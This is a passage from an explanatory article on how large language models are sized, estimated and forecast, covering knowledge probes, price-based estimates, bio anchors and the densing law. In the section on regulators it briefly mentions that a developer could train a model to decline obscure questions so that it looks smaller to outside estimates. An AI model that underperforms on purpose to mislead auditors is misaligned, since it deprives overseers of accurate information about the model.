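At the same total size, replacing some experts with a table improved results on all four tests, and more on reasoning than on trivia. Cheng and colleagues argue that an ordinary model uses its early layers to recognize that a phrase such as "Princess of Wales" is a name, while the table supplies this directly and frees those layers for other work. As evidence, they found that the fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the ordinary one. But tables can't replace experts entirely. In smaller experiments, results were best when tables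 held 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters.

Much of the model's factual knowledge depends on the table. When the team switched off the table's output, the model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 81% to 93% of its reading comprehension scores. The model had never run without the table, so part of the drop may come from the disruption of removing it rather than from lost knowledge.

The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory before the model needs them. Adding a table of 100 billion parameters to a dense model with 8 billion slowed it by only 2.8%. The combined model would nominally have 108 billion parameters but need little more space on the chip than the original.

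### Longer reasoning and repeated answers

Users can also use more computation with an ordinary model. A reasoning model does this by writing out its steps, at about 2N operations per token. A model with 7 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens therefore does about as much arithmetic as one with 70 billion that writes 1,000. Another method is to have the model answer the same question many times, as with the Tiny Recursive Model's 1,000 attempts, and have a program pick the most common answer or one that passes a check.

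*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) compares written reasoning, which lengthens the text the model has to process, with looping, which makes extra passes through the layers without adding text. Looping can still take more memory, because each pass normally stores its own intermediate results for every token. Geiping and colleagues found that their model could overwrite most of these results without losing quality on a chat benchmark.

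The Gemma 4 models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on and off. Google DeepMind compares them with the older 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which ran without reasoning. The smallest Gemma 4 model stores about a fifth as many parameters.

| Test | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 3 27B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 37.5% | 20.8% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 44.0% | 29.1% |
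| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 43.4% | 42.4% |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| Exam questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 67.4% | 70.7% |

The small model does better in mathematics and programming but worse on broad exams. Reasoning probably accounts for part of its lead, but better training may too, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

Chen and colleagues ran a more controlled test using looping. They trained a looped mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion parameters (0.3 billion active) and an ordinary one with 2.9 billion (0.6 billion active), using the same amount of compute for each.

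| Model | Compute per token | BBH | GSM8K | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2.9 billion | 1.0 | 29.8 | 42.9 | 46.9 | 39.8 |
| Looped, 1 pass | 0.4 | 18.6 | 10.5 | 29.2 | 18.2 |
| Looped, 2 passes | 0.8 | 26.7 | 30.0 | 37.6 | 24.1 |
| Looped, 3 passes | 1.1 | 30.1 | 41.0 | 41.6 | 25.6 |
| Looped, 5 passes | 1.8 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 42.2 | 27.0 |

With three or more passes, the smaller model roughly matched the larger one on the two reasoning tests. It stayed far behind on trivia, and the fifth pass hardly helped. It had also trained on about 3 trillion tokens of text, compared with 6 trillion for the larger model, so its weaker recall may not be entirely due to its size.

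Still, extra computation can't easily recover a fact that the model never stored. Results from Geiping's model support this. It scored 38.2% on a set of science questions, against 46.2% for a later 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. When the prompt supplied a relevant fact, the scores rose to 49.2% and 53.4%, which closed about half of the gap.

*Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (2025) expresses added computation directly as added parameters. The method runs the same model in P parallel streams and combines their predictions. In theory, this has the same effect on loss as multiplying the parameter count by

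P^(1/α) × diversity

where α is the exponent of the size term in the scaling law. The diversity factor depends on how much the streams' errors differ. With α = 0.35, as in the corrected Chinchilla formula, two streams give 2^(1/0.35), or about 7, times the diversity factor. If both streams always made the same prediction, combining them would change nothing, so the diversity factor would have to be about 1/7. The theory can't predict where between these cases a real model will fall, so the paper fits a practical version of the law to trained models.

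### One set of weights, several levels of ability

A ranking by parameter count gives each model one place, but a model's ability can depend on how much computation it uses to answer. In Chen and colleagues' test, the looped model scored well below the larger one on BBH with one pass and slightly above it with three, using the same weights each time. A useful ranking would therefore have to report each score with the amount of computation used to produce it. This variation also complicates laws that classify models by training compute alone. The developer of an open-weight model can't know how much computation will go into each answer, because anyone who downloads the model can run more passes, allow longer reasoning or take more samples.

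## Factual knowledge and the sizes of undisclosed models

The effect of parameter count alone is clearest in tests of obscure facts, because longer reasoning does little to help a model answer a question about a fact it never stored. Among open-weight models from many companies, recall of such facts rises steadily with size. Several researchers have used this relation to estimate the undisclosed sizes of other models from their recall. The relation has held up much better than these estimates when checked.

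### How many bits a parameter holds

A model can add two large numbers it has never seen together because one procedure covers every case. The year a particular museum opened is arbitrary, so a model can give it reliably only if it has stored it. Specifying one year out of about 500 plausible ones takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. Parameters hold a limited number of bits, so a model's size limits how many such facts it can store.

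In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual knowledge a model can store by training models on controlled datasets of facts such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). The models stored up to 2 bits per parameter, even when each parameter was rounded to 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. Mixture-of-experts models stored less, about 1.4 bits per parameter.

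*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured memorization by training models on random data. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. Suppose a string takes 700 bits to write down, and a trained model gives it a probability of 2^−300. The model's predictions make it possible to encode the string in 300 bits, so the model has memorized 400 bits. The team trained hundreds of models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, on larger and larger datasets until the total memorized stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

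Both teams found a limit proportional to parameter count, but the constant depends on what the model has to store. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to connect each value with a name and recall it in other contexts, which is probably harder than continuing a string from the training data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used Morris's method with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

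Larger models should know more facts because they have more capacity to store them, but estimating a model's size from its knowledge requires a comparison with models of known size. In principle, one could count the facts a model knows and calculate how many parameters it must have. But nobody can ask about every fact, and the answers to a test contain very little information. At 9 bits per answer and 2 bits per parameter, about 6,000 parameters could hold the answers to 1,400 questions.

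### The Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, made that comparison. Li, chief scientist of the AI assistant company Pine AI, published the first version in April 2026. It worked like this:

1. Li collected 1,400 questions. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, 557 came from the database Wikidata, 345 asked about computer scientists and Li added the other 97.
2. Six "landmark" models of increasing size sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200. A question belonged to the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly. No landmark could answer those in the seventh tier.
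3. Each model earned one point for a right answer, half a point for a partly right answer about a researcher, nothing for declining and minus one for a wrong answer. Its score was the average over the seven tiers.
4. Li fitted a line to the scores of 89 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters: score = 0.132 + 0.147 × log₁₀(parameters in billions).
5. For a closed model, Li put the score into this formula and solved for the number of parameters.

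The first tier of questions includes the capital of Portugal, and the fourth includes the founding year of National Pingtung University of Education (1940). The line fitted to the open models' sizes and scores had an R² of 0.917, so size accounted for about 92% of the variation in their scores. Using this line, the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 9.7 trillion parameters.

According to Li, the relationship is logarithmic because a few facts appear very often in web text and most appear rarely. Each increase in size lets a model store somewhat rarer facts. The logarithm also makes estimates of size from score very sensitive to small changes in the score. One extra percentage point raises the estimated size by 17%, and ten points multiply it by almost five.

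### The audit and the revision

In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan (2026) reran Li's code in May and found two serious problems. Li's paper stated that a tier's score could fall below zero, but the code raised every negative tier score to zero. This helped small models most, because they guess more often. Removing this floor lowered the scores of models with under a billion parameters from about 0.05 to −0.39, but those of models with over 500 billion only from 0.57 to 0.51. The floor had flattened the line, so the same difference in score implied a larger difference in size. Without the floor, ten points of score corresponded to 2.3 times as many parameters instead of almost five times.

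They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions, or 9.4%, as ambiguous or wrong. The only accepted answer to one question, which country Cape Simpson is in, was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too. A quarter of the questions about researchers used a name shared by at least two well-cited researchers.

Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan took the change as evidence that the method was too sensitive to its settings, and did not claim that 1.5 trillion was the true size.

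Li agreed that no single estimate was justified. Li's calculations put GPT-5.5 at between 1.9 and 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the penalty, the floor and which open models were included. Li had chosen the settings that best fitted the open models, but a good fit there does not establish the size of a closed model. One combination with an R² of 0.92 gave 8.8 trillion, and another with 0.88 gave 3.1 trillion. Li also said that AI agents had generated the paper, code and questions in about four days, with no outside review.

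The revised paper drops the penalty, so a wrong answer scores the same as declining to answer. It removes 89 flawed questions and fits the line to 93 models, with an R² of 0.910. The table gives the estimates in trillions of parameters, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Version | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 9.7 (3.2–29.0) | 4.0 (1.3–12.1) |
| Sturgeon and Chan's corrections | 1.5 (0.3–8.3) | 1.1 (0.2–6.5) |
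| Revision | 4.7 (1.5–15.1) | 0.7 (0.2–2.4) |

To check the new line, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of three. The worst predictions included about 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion, and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

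Closed models are harder to size than this check suggests. The largest open model in the fit had 1.6 trillion parameters, so the estimate for GPT-5.5 is an extrapolation well beyond the data. Newer open models such as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, could extend the calibration. GPT-4 allows a rough test because there is an unofficial figure for its size, 1.8 trillion parameters. The revised line converts its score of 68.6% to about 620 billion. The unofficial figure is almost three times as large and only just inside the interval.

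Refusals cause a bigger error. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions and scored 51.1% overall, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined only 15% and scored 72.6%. Most of the gap in scores probably comes from the refusals, but if it were attributed to size alone, the newer model would be about 22 times smaller. The revised estimates for successive Claude Opus models, tested without reasoning, fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals and treats such figures as lower bounds.

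A model's factual knowledge also depends on its training text. Li found that citation counts and similar measures explained only about a third of the variation in how many models recognized a researcher. Models readily recognized some little-cited people because their software was popular, which suggests that recognition depends on how often the relevant fact appears in the text. A closed model trained on unusually rich text about Li's subjects would therefore look larger than it is.

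### What survived

Sturgeon and Chan tried to refute Li's other results, and three of them held up. The main one is that recall rises in proportion to the logarithm of model size. In the revision, each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to recall.

Larger models also tended to score higher in two separate tests. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, found that larger open models answered more questions correctly, though they were not consistently less likely to make up answers. In *JFinBench* (2026), which uses Japanese financial certification exams, the correlation between score and total parameter count was 0.82 across nine open-weight models. Size did not explain all the differences in score. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Kimi K3 by 3.5 points with the same 2.8 trillion parameters, and a DeepSeek model beat three models with a trillion or more parameters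 despite being about half their size.

The second result is that scores at a fixed model size showed no clear rise over time, as they would have if developers had learned to pack more facts into each parameter. Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the data are consistent with no change. Sturgeon and Chan had already tested the earlier data, which ran to April 2026, and also found no meaningful trend after adjusting for developer, model family and scoring method.

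Familiar benchmarks behave differently. Li collected developers' published scores on four of them and fitted each to size and release date.

| Test | Open models | R² with size | Gain per month at fixed size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Probes | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 |

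The more a test depends on reasoning, the less a model's size explains its score and the faster scores improve at a given size. Li presents this as refuting the claim that capability per parameter doubles every few months. Sturgeon and Chan object that the claim was never about rare facts, and they are right that Li's data can't refute it for reasoning.

The data are also consistent with some progress on factual knowledge. The upper end of Li's interval, 0.33 points a month, is about 4 points a year, which on the fitted line equals the gain from making a model 1.8 times larger. The data clearly exclude doubling every 3.5 months, which would be equivalent to making a model almost 11 times larger each year.

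The third result is that total parameters predict recall better than active ones. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models in the revision, R² was 0.67 for the total count and 0.41 for the active count. Part of that gap is a statistical artifact, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range lowers R². In the first version, the typical error in predicting a model's size was only about 13% larger for the active count than for the total count.

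Sturgeon and Chan's corrected line, which estimates size from a model's test score alone, put DeepSeek-V3 at 564 billion parameters. That is far closer to its total of 671 billion than to its 37 billion active parameters. This fits the evidence that adding experts helps a model memorize, even if each expert parameter stores somewhat less than a parameter in a dense model.

### Estimates from price and speed

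The older method estimates a closed model's size from its price and speed, since speed depends partly on how quickly the chips can fetch the model's parameters. Eight chips that each read 4 terabytes a second could read a 200-gigabyte model 160 times a second, but a 1.8-terabyte model only about 18 times. A provider can add chips, but this raises the cost, and the chips then spend more time exchanging data. A model that is both fast and cheap is therefore probably small.

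Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an article for Epoch AI, used this reasoning to estimate the size of GPT-4o:

1. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo reached at most about 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60.
2. Erdil took the unofficial figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4. A model of Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 per chip per hour, then gave the cost of running GPT-4 and smaller versions of it at different speeds.
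3. Allowing for a profit margin, the version that could comfortably match GPT-4o's speed and price was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion parameters.

Erdil warned that the result could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The first version of the Knowledge Probes put GPT-4o at 720 billion parameters. In the revision, GPT-4o's score of 65.4% corresponds to about 390 billion, so the two methods now agree within their stated errors. That is mildly encouraging, although OpenAI has not disclosed the true figure.

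Several of the assumptions are hard to check from outside. If a provider stores parameters at 4 bits instead of 8, the chips can read twice as many in the same time, so a model twice as large could run at the same speed. The profit margin is also a guess. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculated that providers of two open Llama models charged less than twice the cost of renting the chips. Those providers compete to sell the same models, while the developer of a closed model may be able to charge much more.

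Price without speed is a much poorer guide to model size. In *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti (2026) fitted a curve to the prices and sizes of models with known parameter counts, with an R² of 0.46. For models released in 2026, doubling the price quadruples the estimated size. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 is 46 trillion parameters, more than 60 times Li's revised estimate. For GPT-5.2 Pro, which costs twelve times as much as GPT-5.2, it is 145 quadrillion. Premoli and colleagues call that figure probably inaccurate and suggest that prices at the top include a premium unrelated to size. Even among large open models, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that listed prices do not simply rise with total parameters, and that models with similar active counts can have different prices.

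Researchers are trying other ways to estimate model size. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) tests how well models reproduce well-known texts, which gives a lower bound on size and a way to tell which of two models is larger. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) estimates a model's width and depth through the interface that customers use. Its parameter estimates were off by about 65% on average for open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and closed models may be a hundred times larger.

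Li's revised list includes Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at about 3.5 trillion parameters (1.1 to 11.2 trillion). Most circulating figures for later closed models are rumours. The Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026), in *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, reported leaks that GPT-6 has about 10 trillion parameters. In October, 梦瑶 (2026), in *OpenAI新模型12万亿参数大怪物曝光*, reported guesses that another OpenAI model has more than 10 trillion, though the headline gave 12 trillion. Neither report explains how anyone arrived at its figure.

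### What a regulator or forecaster could learn

Combining methods would narrow the range. If recall and serving speed each gave an interval of 3.2-fold either way, and their errors were independent, averaging the two estimates on a logarithmic scale would reduce the interval to about 2.3-fold. That is still too wide for a regulator to reliably tell a model with one trillion parameters from one with two trillion.

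An outside estimate could still expose a gross misstatement. If a developer reported 200 billion parameters for a model that scored like GPT-5.5, the estimate would be more than 20 times the reported size, whereas the largest error Li reports for an open model was sevenfold. But a developer who wanted a model to look small could train it to decline obscure questions, as some developers already do for other reasons.

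Wrong answers may reveal whether a release is a new model or an update of an existing one. Models trained separately seldom invent the same false answer about an obscure fact. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer on 56% of the hard questions that both got wrong, which suggests that they share weights. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the figure was zero, which points to a new training run or a heavily changed model. Li's comparisons between successive versions rest on only 7 to 71 shared errors each, so they are suggestive at best.

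Treating estimated parameter counts as data can mislead forecasters. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, found a significant correlation between size and average score across 17 models, using guessed sizes for three closed ones. The correlation was not significant among the 14 models with public parameter counts.

Factual recall also can't establish training compute on its own, because it is used to estimate total parameters, while compute depends on active parameters and the number of training tokens. If GPT-5.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 3% to 10% of its parameters active, like many open ones, Li's interval corresponds to about 45 billion to 1.5 trillion active parameters. The number of training tokens would still be unknown.

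## Forecasting capability from model size

Forecasting AI progress from model size requires a prediction of how large models will become and a reason to expect certain abilities at that size. Forecasters have had trouble with both since 2020.

### Extrapolating the largest models

OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, about 1,500 times as many. At that rate, the largest models would have passed 100 trillion parameters in early 2022, but growth slowed. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has 1.8 trillion parameters according to an unofficial figure, only about ten times as many as GPT-3 had almost three years earlier. Erdil calculated that even this slower trend would have taken the largest models close to 10 trillion parameters by December 2024. Extending the trend to December 2026 gives about 40 trillion.

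The leading models shrank after GPT-4. The best open-weight models of December 2024, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B, had 123 and 70 billion parameters and did better overall on benchmarks than the original GPT-4. Erdil estimated from price and speed that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and cost more, had about 400 billion. Frontier models had therefore become perhaps ten times smaller while their scores rose, so anyone who judged progress by size in those years would have concluded that models were getting worse.

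Erdil gives several reasons for the change. Demand for AI products jumped after ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the cost of running models began to matter more, and developers trained smaller models on more text or distilled them from larger ones. The Chinchilla results had also persuaded developers that earlier models were too large for their training data. Reasoning gave developers another reason to keep models small, because a model that writes ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees has to produce tokens quickly and cheaply. Finally, developers began generating training text, which let them use more compute without building a larger model.

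In April 2023, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the race for more parameters to the old race for faster processor clocks, which had turned out to be a dead end.

### Whether frontier models have grown again

Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking. The switch to Chinchilla's ratio could happen only once, and better hardware makes larger models affordable. Erdil gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation of models would be larger than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

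Open-weight models have clearly grown, to 2.8 trillion parameters in Kimi K3. 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion, though the article also attributes one of Anthropic's models to OpenAI, so its figures need checking. But the rate of growth depends heavily on the starting point:

| Starting point | Parameters | Growth to Kimi K3 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
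| GPT-3, May 2020 | 175 billion | 16 times | 57% |
| Google's Switch Transformer, January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | 1.75 times | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 671 billion | 4.2 times | 146% |

The research firm Omdia found that frontier models had grown more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021 but only about 5% a year since then, according to Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as "small" models scale up*. The later figure may be so low because its starting point was a model like the Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model.

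These are all total counts. Between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, the total rose by half, but the active count fell. Chang reports that Chinese companies still compete aggressively on price while their models grow, and the lower active count may help explain why.

For closed models, the best evidence comes from recall of obscure facts. By Li's revised estimates, GPT-5.5 is about twelve times as large as GPT-4o. Each estimate is very uncertain, but errors that affect both models equally cancel out in the comparison. The outlet 新智元 instead says that OpenAI did not complete a full-scale training run for a new base model for more than two years after GPT-4o, and that every release up to GPT-5.5 came from further training of a base model from GPT-4o's time. That account is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5's much better recall, since extra training in reasoning is unlikely to teach a model so many obscure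 facts.

So the largest models have probably grown again, and some are probably larger than GPT-4. Outsiders cannot properly score Erdil's first forecast because the companies do not disclose model sizes, and the second runs until about 2028. Extrapolating the trend that led to GPT-4 has given sizes that are far too high. Even the 10 trillion parameters rumoured for GPT-6 would be a quarter of the size that trend implies for the end of 2026.

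Training compute has grown far more steadily than parameter count. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold each year.

### Synapses and biological anchors

Extrapolation can predict when models will reach a certain size, but not what they will be able to do at that size. To estimate that, some forecasters compared models with the human brain, because people often liken parameters to synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, which is at least 570 times as many as GPT-3 has parameters and at least 36 times as many as Kimi K3 has.

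The most influential forecast to use such a comparison was Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford it. In the part of the report to which Cotra gave the most weight, parameter count is an intermediate step:

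1. Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and allowed a transformative model ten times as many, or 10¹⁶.
2. Typical neural networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they run. To work at human speed, Cotra assumed, a model would run 0.1 to 10 times a second. Synapses fire about 0.1 to 2 times a second, people speak about 2.5 words a second, and fast reactions take a tenth of a second.
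3. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, so a model performing 10¹⁶ operations would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra centred the estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, or 300 trillion.
4. A scaling law then converted the parameter count into the number of training examples needed.

Cotra therefore used the number of synapses to help set one of the ranges, and the central estimate came out slightly below that number.

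Training compute is the number of examples, times the length of each in seconds of human-speed experience, times the operations per second. The length is the time it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped, and Cotra considered anything from a second to several years plausible. Suppose the model needs about as many examples as it has parameters, 3 × 10¹⁴, and each lasts 32 seconds at 10¹⁶ operations per second. Training then takes 3 × 10¹⁴ × 32 × 10¹⁶, or about 10³², operations. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives the same figure as the centre of Cotra's estimate for short examples. The centre for the longest examples was about 10³⁷.

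Another anchor set the parameter count equal to the number of bytes in the human genome, roughly 750 million. That is about 400,000 times fewer than 300 trillion, but the median compute requirement, about 10³³ operations, was only 10,000 times lower than the estimate for the longest examples. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 10% and the three versions with 300 trillion parameters a combined 65%. Most of the rest went to anchors based on the computation in a human childhood or in all of evolution, which don't use a parameter count. In the combined forecast, transformative AI had about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030 and a median arrival date of about 2050.

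That now looks too late to most forecasters, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, examines why. It draws on John Crox's comparison of later data with the assumptions of Cotra's model and a 2023 successor. Cotra had been roughly right about spending and chip prices, but had greatly underestimated how fast training methods would improve. Better methods reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year, instead of 1.3. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition for this estimate and had described it as the least researched part of the model. Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better methods, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6.

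Astral Codex Ten puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and the target at about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in about 22 years, while growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in about 12. When Crox put the newer growth rates into the successor model, its predicted date moved to 2030.

By comparison, the parameter estimate hardly affects the date. If 300 trillion parameters were a hundred times too high, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of at most about 100, which would bring the date forward by less than four years at the slower growth rate and less than two at the faster one. Nobody knows yet whether the estimate is too high, because no model clearly meets Cotra's definition. The largest disclosed models are about a hundred times smaller than the central estimate and fall below the bottom of the range.

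The assumed ratio of operations to parameters has proved less accurate. DeepSeek-V3 performs about 0.1 operations per stored parameter for each token, a tenth of Cotra's minimum, while a looped model that reuses its layers 32 times performs about 30. Cotra knew that such designs were possible and mentioned GShard, an early mixture-of-experts model, as an exception. Many of the largest models now use mixture-of-experts designs, so the amount of computation a brain performs no longer corresponds to a particular number of parameters.

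### Capability density

Better training methods were what Cotra's forecast had underestimated. A team at Tsinghua University, led by Sun Maosong with Xiao Chaojun as first author, has tried to measure progress of this kind in parameters. Its capability density is the size of the reference model that would match a model's score, divided by the model's actual size. The calculation has four steps:

1. The team trains a series of small reference models and fits a formula that predicts loss from parameters and training tokens.
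2. It fits an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a benchmark score.
3. It takes the score of the model under study and works backwards through both curves to the size a reference model would need for the same score after training on a trillion tokens. This is the effective parameter count.
4. It divides that number by the model's actual parameter count.

Google's Gemma 2 9B had a density of about 3, so it scored like a reference model with about 27 billion parameters. Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1.

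The team then fitted an exponential trend to the highest density reached by each date and called the result the densing law. In the first version, they used 29 open models and estimated that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. In the later version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, they used 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and estimated a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

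If the law held, density would double about 3.4 times a year (12 / 3.5), increasing almost 11-fold. A developer could then match a 70-billion-parameter model with one of 6.5 billion parameters after one year and one of about 600 million after two.

Google's Gemma models can be used to roughly check the law outside the team's data. The law implies that about a year after the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a model with 2.5 billion parameters should match it. Gemma 4 E2B, which has 2.3 billion parameters plus large embedding tables, did better than Gemma 3 in mathematics and programming with the help of its reasoning mode, but worse on broad exams. The law therefore seems about right for some abilities and too optimistic for others.

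### What density mixes together

Much of the increase in density comes from longer training. Llama 1 trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and the Tsinghua team attributes most of the increase in density to more and better data. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives an idea of how much the quantity of data alone could contribute. The table shows how large a model trained on a trillion tokens would have to be to reach the same loss, with no improvement in methods.

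| Model size | Training tokens | Equivalent size at 1 trillion tokens | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 8 billion | 1 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 23 billion | 2.9 |
| 8 billion | Unlimited | 56 billion | 7 |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
| 405 billion | 15 trillion | None is large enough | Undefined |

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on fifteen times as much text roughly triples its density. The highest density rose about thirtyfold between early 2023 and late 2024, so the amount of text probably explains a good part of the increase but not most of it.

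The last two rows show a flaw in the definition. Reference models trained on only a trillion tokens soon stop improving with size, so a well-trained large model can have an enormous or undefined effective parameter count. The Tsinghua team fitted its own constants and reported a finite density for Llama 3.1 405B, so its numbers differ from these. But the measure will become less stable as models are trained on more text, unless the team changes the reference.

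Growth in density also overstates progress in methods. The number of parameters needed for a given result falls by a factor of almost 11 each year, but the training compute falls by less because the smaller models train on more tokens. If methods reduce that compute by a factor of 3 a year, the figure Astral Codex Ten uses, the number of tokens must rise about 3.6 times. By that rough estimate, a little under half of the growth in density, measured in doublings, comes from needing less compute.

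The reference models are another weak point. The team built them itself, and all had fewer than a billion parameters, so estimating a large model's density requires extrapolating far beyond them. However, the curve from loss to score, fitted on models with under 4 billion parameters, also predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions. If the references were equally too weak or too strong at every size, every density would be wrong by the same factor and the doubling time would not change. An error that varied with size could change the doubling time, because the record-holders were not all the same size.

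Some models may also have seen the benchmark questions in training, which would raise their apparent density. The team tried to limit this by testing only base models, which have not yet gone through the fine-tuning where developers often use material similar to benchmarks. It concedes that many developers now use such material earlier in training too, and plans to use newly written tests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares benchmarks to look for scores that rose suspiciously after a test was published, which can help detect the problem.

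The team's results for compressed models are also evidence against treating density as a measure of how tightly a model packs its abilities. Pruning and distillation are supposed to remove parameters that do little, yet most of the compressed models were less dense than the models they came from. Only Gemma 2 9B, distilled from a 27-billion-parameter model, was denser. The team suspects that the others were trained too little after compression.

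Finally, the law fails for rare facts. Models of a given size recalled them no better in 2026 than in 2023, within the error of the data. Li accepts that density has risen on reasoning benchmarks, but reasoning scores also depend on how much computation a model uses to answer. The Tsinghua team suggests that future versions divide effective operations by actual operations instead of comparing parameter counts. This ratio would be an improvement, but it would no longer measure model size.

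### What predicts benchmark scores

Forecasters can also try to predict scores from training compute, from parameters and tokens together, or from other benchmarks. Parameters and tokens together contain more information than compute, which is roughly six times their product. But the extra information is often worth little. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives these losses for Chinchilla's training compute, divided in five ways:

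| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 trillion | 2.031 |
| 35 billion | 2.8 trillion | 1.979 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 |
| 140 billion | 700 billion | 1.978 |
| 700 billion | 140 billion | 2.028 |

Halving or doubling the optimal model size raises the predicted loss by about 0.005, a difference too small to detect on almost any benchmark. A tenfold departure raises it by about 0.057, as much as cutting training compute almost sixfold. Parameter count therefore adds useful information about heavily overtrained models but very little about models near the optimal size. It also helps predict factual recall, which depends on how much a model can store.

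In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI measured how well compute predicts benchmark scores. Owen extrapolated the average score on the BBH reasoning tasks to models with ten times as much training compute, and was off by about 6 percentage points on average. The typical error for individual tasks was 18 points, which could easily determine whether a model is useful for that task. Compute is therefore a poor predictor of any particular skill, though it forecasts general progress fairly well.

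A forecaster can use a model's scores on simple tests to estimate its performance on harder ones, without knowing its size or compute. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues compared about a hundred public models and found that a few underlying factors accounted for most of the differences in their benchmark scores. Within a family of models, these factors rose smoothly with the logarithm of training compute, but families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute. The drawback is that somebody has to train and test a model first, at least a small one from the same family.

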